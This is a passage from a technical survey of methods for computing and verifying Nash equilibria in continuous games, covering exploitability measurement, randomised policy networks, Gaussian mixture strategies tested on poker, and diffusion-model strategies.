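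The jumps are spread out only if the rivals' bids are spread out. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore require strategies that change neither too fast nor too slowly with the bidder's value, which for a single item means strictly increasing bids. A reserve price can break this condition by making bidders with many different values submit the same bid. The theorems also assume that each bidder's strategy maps each observation to one bid, which rules out mixed strategies.

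### Verification methods with proofs

With independent values, Pieroth and Sandholm bound the gain at every possible value of a bidder (an ex interim guarantee), not only the average gain. The bound is the largest gain found on the grid, plus the dispersion error and a sampling error. The sampling error depends on the pseudo-dimension $d$, a measure of how complex the set of payoff functions is, and its main term is

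$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}.$$

Even for $d=1$, this term falls below 0.01 only after about 5.3 million samples, because the bound has to hold for a continuum of values and bids at once. In an auction for combinations of items, the dispersion bound grows very quickly with the number of items. Ignoring constants, with three bidders and five items it is uninformative unless there are more than $5\times10^{12}$ samples.

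Bidders' values can also be related, for instance when each has its own survey of the same oil field. A bidder can then infer something about its rivals from its survey, but no survey result occurs twice, so each result has only one sample. Pieroth and Sandholm group samples with similar observations and add an error term for how much the rivals' distribution varies within a group. The guarantee then covers only the bidder's average gain over its observations.

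*Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) separates a fast search for an equilibrium from a slower verification at the end. The verification covers all values, including untested ones, because a bidder's best payoff is a convex function of its value. For a fixed bid, the expected payoff is a straight line in the value, and the maximum of many straight lines is convex. Between two tested values, the best payoff therefore lies at or below the line joining the best payoffs at those values. Against the rival above, a bidder's best payoff is $v^2/2$, which is 0.32 at value 0.8 and 0.405 at 0.9. At 0.85, the line gives 0.3625, just above the true 0.36125.

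According to Pieroth and Sandholm, this analysis leaves out the errors from sampling and from the local search for the best bid, so in practice the bound can still be too low.

Sequential games are harder to verify because a deviation must specify an action for everything the player might observe at each stage. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* includes a verifier for such games whose error provably shrinks as the discretisation becomes finer and the number of samples grows, provided the strategies do not change too abruptly. Pieroth and Sandholm point out that the proof gives no explicit error for a particular number of samples and assumes continuous payoffs, so an auction has to be smoothed first.

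### Close to equilibrium and still exploitable

When the equilibrium is known, measuring its distance from the computed strategies takes much less computation than measuring exploitability. *DiffNash* uses this distance to track progress in a Cournot game with up to 30 markets, because estimating exploitability at every iteration would take too much computation. But a smaller distance doesn't always mean lower exploitability, which also depends on how steep the payoffs are.

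Kubíček and colleagues use a "rotational game" in which each player picks a point in the square $[-1,1]^2$ and the main part of the payoff is multiplied by 20. The equilibrium is at the centre. The table shows what happens in three games when one player is 0.01 away from equilibrium in one coordinate and the other is exactly at equilibrium.

| Game | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Cournot duopoly | 0.000125 |
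| $xy$ on $[-1,1]$ | 0.01 |
| Rotational game | 0.2 |

In the Cournot game, a small error changes the rival's best quantity only slightly. In the other two games, it makes the opponent's payoff rise all the way to one edge of its action set, so the opponent gains by moving to that edge. The rotational game multiplies that gain by 20 and adds to it through cubic terms. Kubíček and colleagues accordingly found that exploitability stayed high there even when the strategies were geometrically very close to the equilibrium.

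Payoffs in the rotational game reach almost 68, so 0.2 is 0.3% of the maximum. In the ten-bidder auctions, neural pseudogradient ascent learned inaccurate bids that cost the bidders very little.

### Comparing numbers from different papers

Papers define exploitability differently. If two players could gain 0.1 and 0.3, most of the papers on continuous games report the sum, 0.4. Timbers and colleagues divide the sum by the number of players, which gives 0.2, and *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* takes the larger gain, 0.3. Papers can also differ in which strategy profile they measure. In one experiment, Kubíček and colleagues set the random spread of their strategies to zero before measuring, so the result describes the average actions, not the random strategies used in training.

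The quality of the search also varies, even within a paper. *DiffNash* includes a symmetric version of Colonel Blotto whose payoffs add up over battlefields. This lets the verifier divide the budget into 1,024 units and find the best allocation on that grid exactly, adding one battlefield at a time. With six battlefields, this takes about 3 million steps instead of a search through 9.5 trillion allocations. The forest game has no such structure, so its exploitability is computed with the evolutionary search. All methods face the same evaluation within each game, so rankings within a game are more trustworthy than comparisons between games.

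Even then, a ranking can mislead. In the poker example, always calling is 0.83 worse than always folding, but the trained response shows a difference of only 0.11. Confidence intervals over several training runs do not reveal this error, because they measure only how much the runs differ.

Suppose two papers report exploitabilities of 0.05 and 0.08 for the same game, one from a trained response and the other from the maximum of noisy averages. The difference is smaller than the bias of 0.07 per player calculated above, so it does not establish which strategy is better. A fairer test runs every available search against both strategies, measures each deviation found with fresh samples, and compares the largest gains. A useful first check is to run the searches on a game whose exploitability is known, such as the pursuit game with player 2 at 0.2 and player 1 mixing equally between $-1$ and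 1, where they should give 0.44.

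## Neural networks that randomise their actions

An accurate measure of exploitability does not help if the solver's strategies cannot get close to an equilibrium. A typical strategy network maps what a player observes to one action. In a game without private information, such as the pursuit game, the observation never changes, so the network plays the same action every time. In the pursuit game, its exploitability therefore cannot fall below 1, however long it trains.

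Deterministic networks succeed in ordinary auctions because rivals do not know a bidder's private value and so cannot predict its bid. If a bidder has no private information, a deterministic network makes its bid predictable. Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction for an item whose value $v$, uniform between 0 and 1, is the same for both, but only bidder 1 knows it. In equilibrium, bidder 1 bids $v/2$ and bidder 2 picks a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 0.5, so either bidder wins with probability $2b$ when it bids $b$. Bidder 1 earns $2b(v-b)$ on average, which is highest at $b=v/2$. Bidder 2 wins with a bid of $b$ when the item is worth less than $2b$. The items it wins are worth $b$ on average, so it breaks even at every bid. If bidder 2 always bid the same positive amount, bidder 1 could narrowly outbid it whenever the item was worth more than that, and bidder 2 would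 win only items worth less than it paid.

### Noise as an input

Martin and Sandholm solve this problem with randomised policy networks, which take random numbers as an additional input. The player draws a noise vector $\xi$ from a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, and feeds it into the network beside the observation $o$:

$$a=f_\theta(o,\xi).$$

Each draw of $\xi$ gives a different action, so the weights $\theta$ determine a distribution over actions for each observation. A deterministic network is the special case with no noise inputs.

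In an all-pay auction, for example, every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or not. If two bidders both know the value $v$, one equilibrium is for each to bid uniformly between 0 and $v$. A bid of $b$ then wins with probability $b/v$, so its average winnings are $b$, the same as the amount paid. A network can play this strategy by turning a uniform random number $q$ between 0 and 1 into the bid $qv$, and the same weights work for every $v$.

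Strategies with gaps between their actions are harder to represent. Player 1 in the pursuit game should play $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, but the output of such a network varies continuously with its input, so it can rise steeply from $-1$ to $1$ but cannot jump. If it makes this rise as a Gaussian input $\xi$ goes from $-0.05$ to $0.05$, about 4% of the actions fall in between.

The network outputs actions but not their probabilities, so the solver cannot use the usual policy gradient estimate, which requires the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. It can still perturb the weights, because that requires only payoffs. One run with freshly drawn noise gives an unbiased sample of a strategy's expected payoff, so the solver can treat the noise as part of the simulator's randomness and estimate the pseudo-gradient from central differences.

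### One number per worker

The payoff queries take most of the time, so Martin and Sandholm spread them over many machines. All workers start with the same weights for every player and the same random seed. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Each worker takes on one player, according to a list that all workers share.
2. Every worker draws the random directions $z_j$ of all the workers. Because the seeds match, the draws are identical everywhere.
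3. Worker $j$, assigned to player $i$, runs the game twice, with player $i$'s weights shifted by $\varepsilon z_j$ and by $-\varepsilon z_j$ and the other players' weights fixed. It divides the difference between player $i$'s two payoffs by $2\varepsilon$ to get a single number $\delta_j$.
4. The worker sends $\delta_j$ to a coordinator, which sends the full list of numbers back to everyone.
5. For each player, every worker averages $\delta_jz_j$ over the workers assigned to that player and moves the player's weights along the result.

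All workers do the same arithmetic, so their copies of the strategies stay identical. With ten workers and two players, 20 runs give each player an average over five random directions, and each worker sends one number and receives ten. If workers sent gradients instead, each gradient would contain 141 numbers for a network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of ten units, and millions for a large network.

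The scheme extends the shared-seed technique of Salimans and colleagues to several players, each with its own gradient and optimiser. Workers can also join or leave. If the coordinator drops out, the others elect a new one, and a new worker needs only the current weights and the states of the random number generator and optimisers.

### A mixed equilibrium to check by hand

In the visibility game, each player picks a point in $[0,1]$ and earns the distance from it to the next higher point, or to 1 if no point is higher. The game is a good test because its equilibrium is mixed and known exactly. Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Tuttle (2008) devised it in *A game of timing and visibility* as a model of competing publications. They characterised the equilibrium for two players and gave an algorithm that approximates the symmetric equilibrium for more than two.

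No pair of single points is close to equilibrium. If the lower player is at $x$ and the upper one at $y$, they earn $y-x$ and $1-y$, for a total of $1-x$. The upper player could earn almost $1-x$ by moving to just above $x$. The lower player could earn $y$ by moving to 0, or almost $1-y$ by moving to just above $y$. Exploitability is therefore at least the larger of $y$ and $1-y$, which is never below 0.5.

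To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose the rival's point has density $p$ and a player at $x$ moves up by a tiny amount $dx$. The next higher point is now closer by $dx$, which costs $dx$. With probability $p(x)\,dx$ the player overtakes the rival, and its payoff jumps from almost 0 to $1-x$. The player is indifferent when the two effects cancel, so

$$(1-x)\,p(x)=1,\qquad p(x)=\frac1{1-x}.$$

The probability between 0 and $c$ is $-\ln(1-c)$, which reaches 1 at $c=1-1/e\approx0.632$, so the density stops there.

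The payoff of any point $x$ in this interval against the density is

$$\int_0^x\frac{1-x}{1-y}\,dy+\int_x^{1-1/e}\frac{y-x}{1-y}\,dy.$$

The first integral, for rivals below $x$, equals $-(1-x)\ln(1-x)$. The second, for rivals above $x$, equals $(1-x)\,[1+\ln(1-x)]-(1-1/e-x)$. When the two are added, the logarithms cancel, leaving $(1-x)-(1-1/e-x)=1/e\approx0.368$ for every $x$. A point above $1-1/e$ is always the highest and earns $1-x$, less than $1/e$. No deviation is profitable, so the density is an equilibrium strategy.

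A network with one noise input can easily represent this strategy. If $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $1-e^{-q}$ has the right distribution, so the network only has to learn this slightly curved function. It would not learn the function from the simulator's derivatives, for the same reason as in a first-price auction. In any single run, the derivative of a player's payoff with respect to its own point is $-1$, and following it would push both players to 0.

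### The experiments

Martin and Sandholm used the same small networks throughout, with two hidden layers of ten units. They perturbed the weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and estimated each gradient from a single random direction, which takes two runs. They then updated the weights by plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They repeated every setting with 20 random seeds and plotted exploitability, measured on a grid of deviations, over 100 million steps.

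The learning rate was so small and the training so long because the slope estimates are noisy. At the equilibrium of the visibility game, payoffs have a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the two runs of a pair use fresh random numbers, the estimated slope for each weight has a standard deviation of about 15, even though payoffs never exceed 1. Over $10^8$ steps, these errors mostly cancel and move a weight by only about 0.15, while a steady slope of 0.01 moves it by 1.

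The output layer keeps actions feasible. In Colonel Blotto, a softmax turns the outputs into shares of the budget. In the auctions, the published version squares the output so that bids cannot be negative. Replacing negative outputs with zero is more common, but it sometimes left a network stuck from the start. If the initial weights gave a negative output for every value, small changes to the weights had no effect on the network's bids or payoff.

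In Colonel Blotto with three battlefields and equal budgets, the possible divisions of the budget form a triangle. In Gross and Wagner's solution, the player draws a point uniformly from the surface of a hemisphere standing on the triangle's inscribed circle and projects it straight down onto the triangle. Each battlefield then receives an amount that is uniform between 0 and 2/3 of the budget. An opponent who puts a share $a$ of its budget on a battlefield wins it with probability $1.5a$, up to $a=2/3$, so no division of the budget wins more than 1.5 battlefields on average. Since that is half of the three battlefields, the strategy is optimal.

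In a second version of the game, the simulator draws each player's budget uniformly between 0 and 1 and reveals both, so one network has to learn a different mixture for every pair of budgets. To Martin and Sandholm's knowledge, earlier methods for continuous Blotto could not learn strategies that generalise across budgets.

The chopstick auction sells three items in separate first-price auctions to two bidders. Any two items together are worth 1, a single item is worth nothing, and a third adds nothing. Balázs Szentes and Robert Rosenthal derived its equilibrium in *Three-object two-bidder simultaneous auctions* (2003). Each bidder draws its three bids uniformly from the surface of the tetrahedron with corners $(0,0,0)$, $(\frac12,\frac12,0)$, $(\frac12,0,\frac12)$ and $(0,\frac12,\frac12)$. A bidder can do this by drawing the first two bids $a$ and $b$ independently and uniformly between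 0 and 0.5, then tossing a coin to choose the third bid, which is either $|a-b|$ or the smaller of $a+b$ and $1-a-b$. All points inside the tetrahedron are also best responses to this strategy, so moving inside from the surface doesn't lower a bidder's expected payoff. The learned bids nevertheless came closer to the tetrahedron during training.

Martin and Sandholm varied the number of noise inputs in each game. Deterministic networks did badly in the Blotto and visibility games, the all-pay auction, and the auction where only one bidder knows the value.

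| Game | Coordinates of an action | Dimension of the known equilibrium | Effect of the noise inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto, equal budgets | 3, with a fixed sum | 2 | one is slightly better than none; two or more work well |
| Chopstick auction | 3 | 2 | two work about as well as more |
| Visibility game | 1 | 1 | none is very poor; one converges; more converge faster |

In the visibility game, the learned distribution had the correct cutoff near 0.632.

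### Why too few noise inputs fail

Part of this pattern follows from Sard's theorem. If a function from $n$ to $m$ dimensions is smooth enough, the points where its derivative matrix has rank below $m$ map to a set of volume zero. When $n<m$, the rank is below $m$ everywhere, so the function's whole range has volume zero. A network with one noise input can therefore only produce actions along a curve, and it cannot reproduce a distribution that fills an area.

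The number of noise inputs a network needs depends on the dimension of the set on which the equilibrium puts its actions, not on the number of coordinates an action has. Actions in the chopstick auction have three coordinates, but the equilibrium puts them on the surface of a tetrahedron, which is two-dimensional, so a network with two noise inputs can map its noise onto that surface.

The theorem still allows a close approximation. A curve that winds back and forth across a square, passing close to every point, can approximate a uniform distribution over the square as closely as desired. But the function that traces the curve has to change direction many times. Martin and Sandholm cite bounds by Bolton Bailey and Matus Telgarsky, which imply that a network needs to be large to do this well, and a network with two layers of ten units is not large.

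In Blotto, this does not fully explain the failure with one noise input, because the game has an optimal strategy that lies on a simple curve. The strategy picks a point uniformly at random from the perimeter of the triangle with corners $(\frac23,\frac13,0)$, $(0,\frac23,\frac13)$ and $(\frac13,0,\frac23)$. The first battlefield's share runs from 2/3 to 0 along one side, from 0 to 1/3 along the next, and from 1/3 to 2/3 along the last. Overall it is uniform between 0 and 2/3, and so are the other two shares. Expected payoffs depend only on how each battlefield's share is distributed, so this strategy is as good as the hemisphere strategy. A network with one noise input can play it by tracing three straight segments, yet training with one noise input did not reach an equilibrium. The obstacle was probably the search for good weights, not the range of strategies the network can represent.

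This would also explain why extra noise inputs speed up learning in the visibility game, even though one is enough. More inputs give a network more ways to produce the same distribution, some of which may be easier to reach from a random start.

### Cost

Each gradient estimate takes two runs, so 100 million steps take 200 million runs for each player. Martin and Sandholm followed the strategies in the visibility game for 300 million steps. At one second per run, 200 million runs would take more than six years on one machine. That total is small compared with the auction experiments of Heidekrüger and colleagues, which used as many runs in about twelve steps.

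A grid takes far less computation for games this small. The 231 ways of dividing a Blotto budget in units of 1/20 give a table of 53,361 payoffs, which a linear program can solve exactly. An opponent could exploit the solution by putting slightly more than a multiple of 1/20 on each of two battlefields and slightly less on the third, but a finer grid reduces that loss. The networks should do better in games too large for a grid, but the experiments only go up to three coordinates, so they do not show how the number of steps grows with dimension.

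### Convergence without a guarantee

No theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Martin and Sandholm write that known convergence results apply to most of their experiments, but the results they cite require a monotone game, a suitable potential or a symmetric auction. A game over network weights is generally not monotone, even when the underlying game is simple. Suppose player 1 in the pursuit game has a network with one weight $\theta$ and plays $\theta$ or $-\theta$ on a coin toss. The weights $1$ and $-1$ give the same optimal strategy, but with their average, 0, the player always chooses the worst action. In a monotone game, each player's payoff must be concave in its own parameters, but player 1's payoff against a rival at 0 is $\theta^2$, which is convex. The gradient is also zero at $\theta=0$, so training could stall at the worst strategy.

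The symmetry argument for auctions does not help either, because this algorithm gives each player its own weights.

Martin and Sandholm also tried extragradient, optimistic and other corrected updates, but none improved on simultaneous gradient ascent. The tiny learning rate explains why the strategies did not spiral outwards, but not why the networks converged. In the game $xy$, $10^8$ exact steps of size $10^{-6}$ would increase the squared distance from the equilibrium by only 0.01%, while the players would circle the equilibrium about 16 times without getting any closer. The evidence for convergence is therefore the 20 runs per setting and the match with known equilibria.

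### What the claim to be first covers

Martin and Sandholm believe they were the first to solve games under three conditions at once: the game can be of any kind, the mixed strategies are unrestricted, and the solver receives only payoffs. Each condition excludes some earlier work. Other researchers had computed mixed equilibria of continuous Blotto games by building up finite sets of strategies, but they found best responses with a grid or an integer program, which is difficult for general payoffs in many dimensions. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, already turned noise into samples, but they learn from gradients.

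The new step was to train such networks on the payoffs of an arbitrary game. "Solve" here means reaching a low estimated exploitability in two-player games with at most three action coordinates. "Unrestricted" describes what a large enough network could represent, and networks with ten units per layer are more limited.

### Randomised networks as a baseline

Noise inputs have since become a standard option. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) uses them in games that may need mixed strategies. In 2026 Kubíček and colleagues compared their Gaussian mixtures with several baselines, including randomised policy networks. They trained these networks with 16 noise inputs, a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, batches of 256 and optimistic updates instead of plain gradient ascent. Each training run took less than ten minutes on one processor core, so the method does not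 always need hundreds of millions of steps.

That comparison covered only one-shot games, in which players act once and simultaneously. Kubíček and colleagues consider the networks hard to extend to large sequential games and left them out of their sequential experiments. Their abstract reports advantages over two methods based on best responses in sequential games, which is no evidence against randomised networks.

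Another objection, raised in *DiffNash*, is that in high-dimensional action spaces, neural strategies of this kind can suffer from mode collapse, in which a network plays only some of the separate groups of actions that the equilibrium mixes. The payoffs do little to prevent this, because a single best response earns as much as any mixture against fixed opponents, and a predictable strategy earns less only once opponents react to it. Other methods add a reward for randomness, usually the entropy of the strategy, but computing entropy requires the probabilities of the actions, which a randomised policy network does not provide.

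## Gaussian mixtures and diffusion models as mixed strategies

Unlike a randomised policy network, a list of actions with a probability attached to each can have gaps between the actions it plays, and it gives the probability of every action. A grid is such a list with the actions fixed in advance. If the solver can adjust the actions as well as their probabilities, a short list may be enough where a grid would need millions of points.

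### Learning where the points are

Let player 1 have points $x_i$ with probabilities $w_i$, and player 2 points $y_j$ with probabilities $q_j$. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, update the positions and the probabilities together:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+s\sum_j q_j\nabla_x u(x_i,y_j),\qquad w_i\leftarrow\frac1W\,w_i\exp\Big(s'\sum_j q_j\,u(x_i,y_j)\Big),$$

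where $W$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each point climbs its own payoff, and points that earn more gain probability. Player 2 does the same with the signs reversed.

Suppose player 1 in the pursuit game has its points at $-1$ and $1$ but plays $1$ with probability 0.6. Player 2's best response is the average, 0.2, against which $-1$ earns 1.44 and $1$ earns 0.64. With $s'=0.5$, one update of the probabilities lowers that of $1$ to 0.501.

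The result depends on the starting positions. If player 1's points start close together, at 0.29 and 0.30, and player 2 starts at 0, both points move to 1 under small steps, and so does player 2. Exploitability is then 4. Changing the points' probabilities does not help, because both points are now the same action.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that the average strategy over a run becomes an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium even in games without concave payoffs. The proof requires the positions to move slowly compared with the probabilities and the initial points to cover the whole action set, which can take a number of points exponential in the dimension. Far fewer were enough in their tests on spheres with random polynomial payoffs, where 50 and 100 points gave nearly the same error. Keeping the points fixed and changing only their probabilities worked about as well in low dimensions but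 much worse in high ones, where few fixed points lie near good actions.

*An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Wang and Chizat, 2022) uses proximal steps, each of which follows the gradient at the point where the step ends. The paper proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but only when the method starts close to a well-behaved equilibrium.

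A third approach keeps a probability density over all actions. In *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018) multiply the density at each action by the exponential of its payoff, and prove an error of order $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ rounds, even with noisy payoffs. They sample actions from this density with Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps with added noise. Because storing every past sample takes a lot of memory, they also propose replacing each distribution with its mean. This worked for the image-generating networks they studied, but in the pursuit game it would replace player 1's mixture of $-1$ and $1$ with 0, its worst action.

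All three methods need payoff gradients to place the actions, but only payoffs to change the probabilities. A solver could estimate these gradients by central differences, but with 50 points per player and ten coordinates per point, checking every pair would take 50,000 runs per player at each step. If payoffs are discontinuous, the gradient at a single point may also be useless.

### From points to Gaussians

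*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* replaces each point by a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. The player draws a component $k$ with probability $w_k$ and then an action $a=\mu_k+\sigma_kz$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. Because the strategy has a known density, the payoffs of the sampled actions are enough to estimate every gradient. Let $A$ be the payoff minus the average payoff the player expected. One sample then gives these estimates:

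$$\frac{A\,z}{\sigma_k}\ \text{ for the mean},\qquad A\,(z^2-1)\ \text{ for }\log\sigma_k,\qquad A\,(\mathbb 1[j=k]-w_j)\ \text{ for the log-weight of component }j.$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[j=k]$ is 1 for the component drawn and 0 for the others.

In the pursuit game, suppose player 2 stays at 0 and player 1 draws a component with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. For simplicity, let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$, so player 1's action is 1.0 or 0.8. These actions earn 1.00 and 0.64, which average 0.82. Subtracting this average from either payoff and multiplying by $z/0.1$ gives $0.18/0.1=1.8$, the true slope of the payoff at 0.9.

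These are the policy gradient estimates described earlier, except that the random spread is now part of the strategy, so the estimates are unbiased for the strategy as played. However, the strategy can never put all its weight on a single point. The standard deviations also need a positive minimum $\sigma_{\min}$, because the gradient estimate for a component's mean contains the factor $1/\sigma_k$. If the rival's randomness makes payoffs vary by about 0.5, a component with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives estimates that vary by about 500, or 31 after averaging a batch of 256.

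### Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization

Kubíček and colleagues call their algorithm Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization. A neural network takes the current state of the game and outputs the weights, means and standard deviations. Both players train at the same time by playing each other, and each update minimises two losses, one for the choice of component and one for the Gaussian drawn:

$$\mathcal L_w=-\mathbb E[\rho_w]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(w,w^M)-\alpha_wH(w),$$
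$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal N}=-\mathbb E[\rho_{\mathcal N}]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal N_k,\mathcal N_k^M)-\alpha_{\mathcal N}H(\mathcal N_k).$$

The first term of each rewards choices that did better than expected. Here $r$ is the ratio of a choice's new probability to its old one, and $\rho$ is the smaller of $rA$ and the same product with $r$ limited to a narrow range around 1. This limit prevents one batch of data from changing the strategy much. PPO, which the researchers also use to train best responses, limits its updates in the same way.

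The second term penalizes moving away from a reference strategy, the "magnet" of the name, which the solver replaces with the current strategy every 500 to 20,000 updates. The penalty prevents the cycling of plain gradient ascent. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It has no closed form for two mixtures, so the algorithm uses an upper bound, the divergence between the two sets of weights plus the divergences between matching components. The last term rewards entropy $H$, or randomness, which keeps the player exploring.

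For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $(\mu-\mu^M)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The penalty on the means is then the quadratic one from the section on learning dynamics, with weight $\eta/\sigma^2$, which grows quickly as a component narrows. With $\eta=0.2$, moving a mean by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.1 at $\sigma=0.1$, and of 1 at $\sigma\approx 0.03$. In the poker experiment, this penalty kept the means almost still until the researchers reduced $\eta$ for the Gaussians tenfold, to 0.02.

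### What the two theorems cover

Both theorems concern a single Gaussian per player. The first assumes that the payoff gradients, taken with respect to means and standard deviations, change at most $L_V$ times as fast as those parameters. If

$$\eta>L_V\max(\sigma_1^M,\sigma_2^M)^2$$

for the reference strategy's standard deviations, and the step size is small enough, gradient steps shrink the squared distance to a unique point by a constant factor each time. For the game $xy$ with a reference standard deviation of 0.1, any $\eta$ above 0.01 is enough.

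The proof does not require a monotone game, because a strong enough penalty makes any smooth game strongly monotone. But the method can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, and replacing the reference does not always help. In the pursuit game, if both means start at 0 and the standard deviations stay small, the means remain at 0, although player 1 could gain almost 1 by moving.

The second theorem rules out such games. It requires a payoff that is concave in the maximising player's action and convex in the other's, with continuous second derivatives. All standard deviations stay at $\sigma_{\min}$, $\eta$ exceeds $L_V\sigma_{\min}^2$, and the solver finds each penalised solution exactly before it replaces the reference. The references then converge to a strategy pair with exploitability at most

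$$\frac{M_1+M_2}{2}\,\sigma_{\min}^2,$$

where $M_i$ is the largest size of the payoff's second derivative in player $i$'s action.

The bound is exact for the payoff $-x^2+y^2+xy$. At equilibrium both means are 0, and each player could gain $\sigma_{\min}^2$ by dropping its noise. The total gain, $2\sigma_{\min}^2$, equals the bound because $M_1=M_2=2$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.02. In practice, sampling noise can raise exploitability well above the bound. When Kubíček and colleagues estimated the gradients from samples without a neural network, exploitability settled near 0.01 in their test games, while a $\sigma_{\min}$ of 0.001 would allow exploitability of about a millionth.

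Successive references never move farther from the equilibrium, but a later reference can be more exploitable than an earlier one. The theorem also excludes discontinuous payoffs, and therefore auctions. There is no convergence proof for mixtures of several components whose weights, means and standard deviations all change at once. Earlier work on finite games covers only the case where the weights change and the Gaussians stay fixed.

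### One-shot and sequential games

The one-shot tests compared the mixture with single-Gaussian PPO, randomised policy networks and two methods that train best responses. One of these two, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a best response and adds it to a growing set of strategies. The mixture had four components, except in the game $xy$, where it had one. A separate experiment varied the number of components and compared the result with an evenly spaced grid of the same size.

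| Game | Equilibrium | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $xy$ on $[-1,1]$ | any two strategies with mean 0 | a symmetric grid is exact; the Gaussian's own noise limits the mixture |
| Two-point game on $[-2,2]$ | $-1$ with probability 0.3, $1$ with probability 0.7 | three components converge reliably; a grid without $-1$ and $1$ never gets very close |
| Glicksberg–Gross game on $[0,1]$ | spread over the whole interval | PSRO ends closer than the mixture; the grid is best with six points |

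Two components should be enough for the two-point game, but the result of training then depends on where they start. If both start above 1, only very strong exploration would move one to $-1$. The two points at 0.29 and 0.30 in the pursuit game failed for the same reason.

The Glicksberg–Gross game has an equilibrium that no finite mixture of narrow Gaussians can match exactly. PSRO gets closer to it than the mixture does because it adds one Gaussian per iteration and ends with more of them. Adding grid points made the grid's result worse, because the entropy bonus pushes the strategy towards playing every point equally often. The mixture is less sensitive to the bonus, because a component that the bonus keeps in use can move to where it does less harm.

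The sequential games were Kuhn poker, with three cards and one bet, Leduc poker, with six cards and two betting rounds, and versions of Colonel Blotto with three or five turns. PPO with a single Gaussian found a good strategy only in Leduc. The mixture learned almost as fast as the single Gaussian and came close to equilibrium in all four games.

According to the paper's abstract, the mixture matches or beats the final strategies of PSRO with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. According to the discussion of the experiments, however, PSRO ends closer to equilibrium when it is trained for longer. The mixture's advantage is therefore clearest when simulator runs are scarce. The exact size of this advantage is uncertain because exploitability is computed exactly only for Kuhn poker, while the other three games use the PPO-trained estimate described earlier.

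### No-limit poker

The largest test was heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, with each player starting with 200 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets). The network could fold, call, bet everything, or choose a bet size as a fraction of the pot. It drew the bet size from a mixture of five Gaussians, whose means started at about 0.33, 0.58, 1, 1.73 and 3 times the pot. After four days of self-play on one graphics processor, the network played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 annual computer poker competition. It won $13.5\pm36.7$ thousandths of a big blind per hand, a statistical tie.

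The network trains on bets of many sizes, whereas a grid-based strategy is computed only for the sizes on its grid. An unusual bet from the opponent is therefore less likely to fall outside what the network was trained on.

A tie with Slumbot does not show that the strategy is near equilibrium. The researchers also ran local best response, the poker-specific search for weaknesses described earlier, and report a value of $-1{,}623\pm159$ thousandths of a big blind per hand, but they do not say whether the negative sign means that the network or the search lost. If the network lost, this simple search wins 1.6 big blinds per hand from it, more than twice the 0.75 that anyone wins from a player who always folds. If the search lost, it found no weakness.

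The training runs also showed that a finite mixture can stop covering some actions. In early versions, each checkpoint beat the previous ones while results against Slumbot got substantially worse, because the network had stopped trying some bets and its play after those bets deteriorated. The researchers made the network choose a random option 1% of the time and stopped lowering the probability of options that were already very unlikely.

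### Training a diffusion model on payoffs

A mixture needs a component for every separate group of actions that the equilibrium uses. If five identical guards may each stand in any of four places, there are 56 arrangements, and a mixture over the joint action may need a component for each. *DiffNash* instead represents each player's strategy by a diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and removes the noise in 20 small steps, calling a neural network at each step. This produces a latent action, which a fixed function converts into a feasible action, such as an allocation that respects a budget.

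The solver changes the strategy by the multiplicative rule that also appears in the methods for grids and in the work of Hsieh and colleagues:

$$\pi^{\text{new}}(a)=\frac1Z\,\pi(a)\,e^{u(a)/\tau}.$$

Here $u(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the rival's current strategy, $\tau$ sets the step size, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. On a grid, the solver can apply the rule to one point at a time. A diffusion model cannot be updated this way, and the usual way of training one requires samples from $\pi^{\text{new}}$, which are not available.

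In ordinary training, the solver takes an example $a_0$, mixes it with noise $z$ to get $a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$, and trains the network $S_\theta$ to predict the direction back towards the example. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. *DiffNash* draws $a_0$ from the current strategy $\pi$ and weights each example by its payoff:

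$$\mathbb E_{a_0\sim\pi,\,z}\left[e^{u(a_0)/\tau}\,\Big\|S_\theta(a_t,t)+\frac{z}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big\|^2\right].$$

This has the same minimiser as ordinary training on examples from $\pi^{\text{new}}$, because for any function $f$, the average of $f$ under $\pi^{\text{new}}$ equals the average of $e^{u/\tau}f$ under $\pi$, divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on the network's weights, it doesn't affect which weights are best, and the solver never has to compute it.

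In the pursuit game with player 2 at 0.2 and $\tau=1$, a sampled action of $-1$ gets weight $e^{1.44}\approx4.2$, an action of $1$ gets 1.9, and an action of 0.2 gets 1. Training on these weighted examples moves player 1's strategy towards both ends of the interval, but more towards $-1$. The solver needs only payoff values, and the payoff function can be discontinuous.

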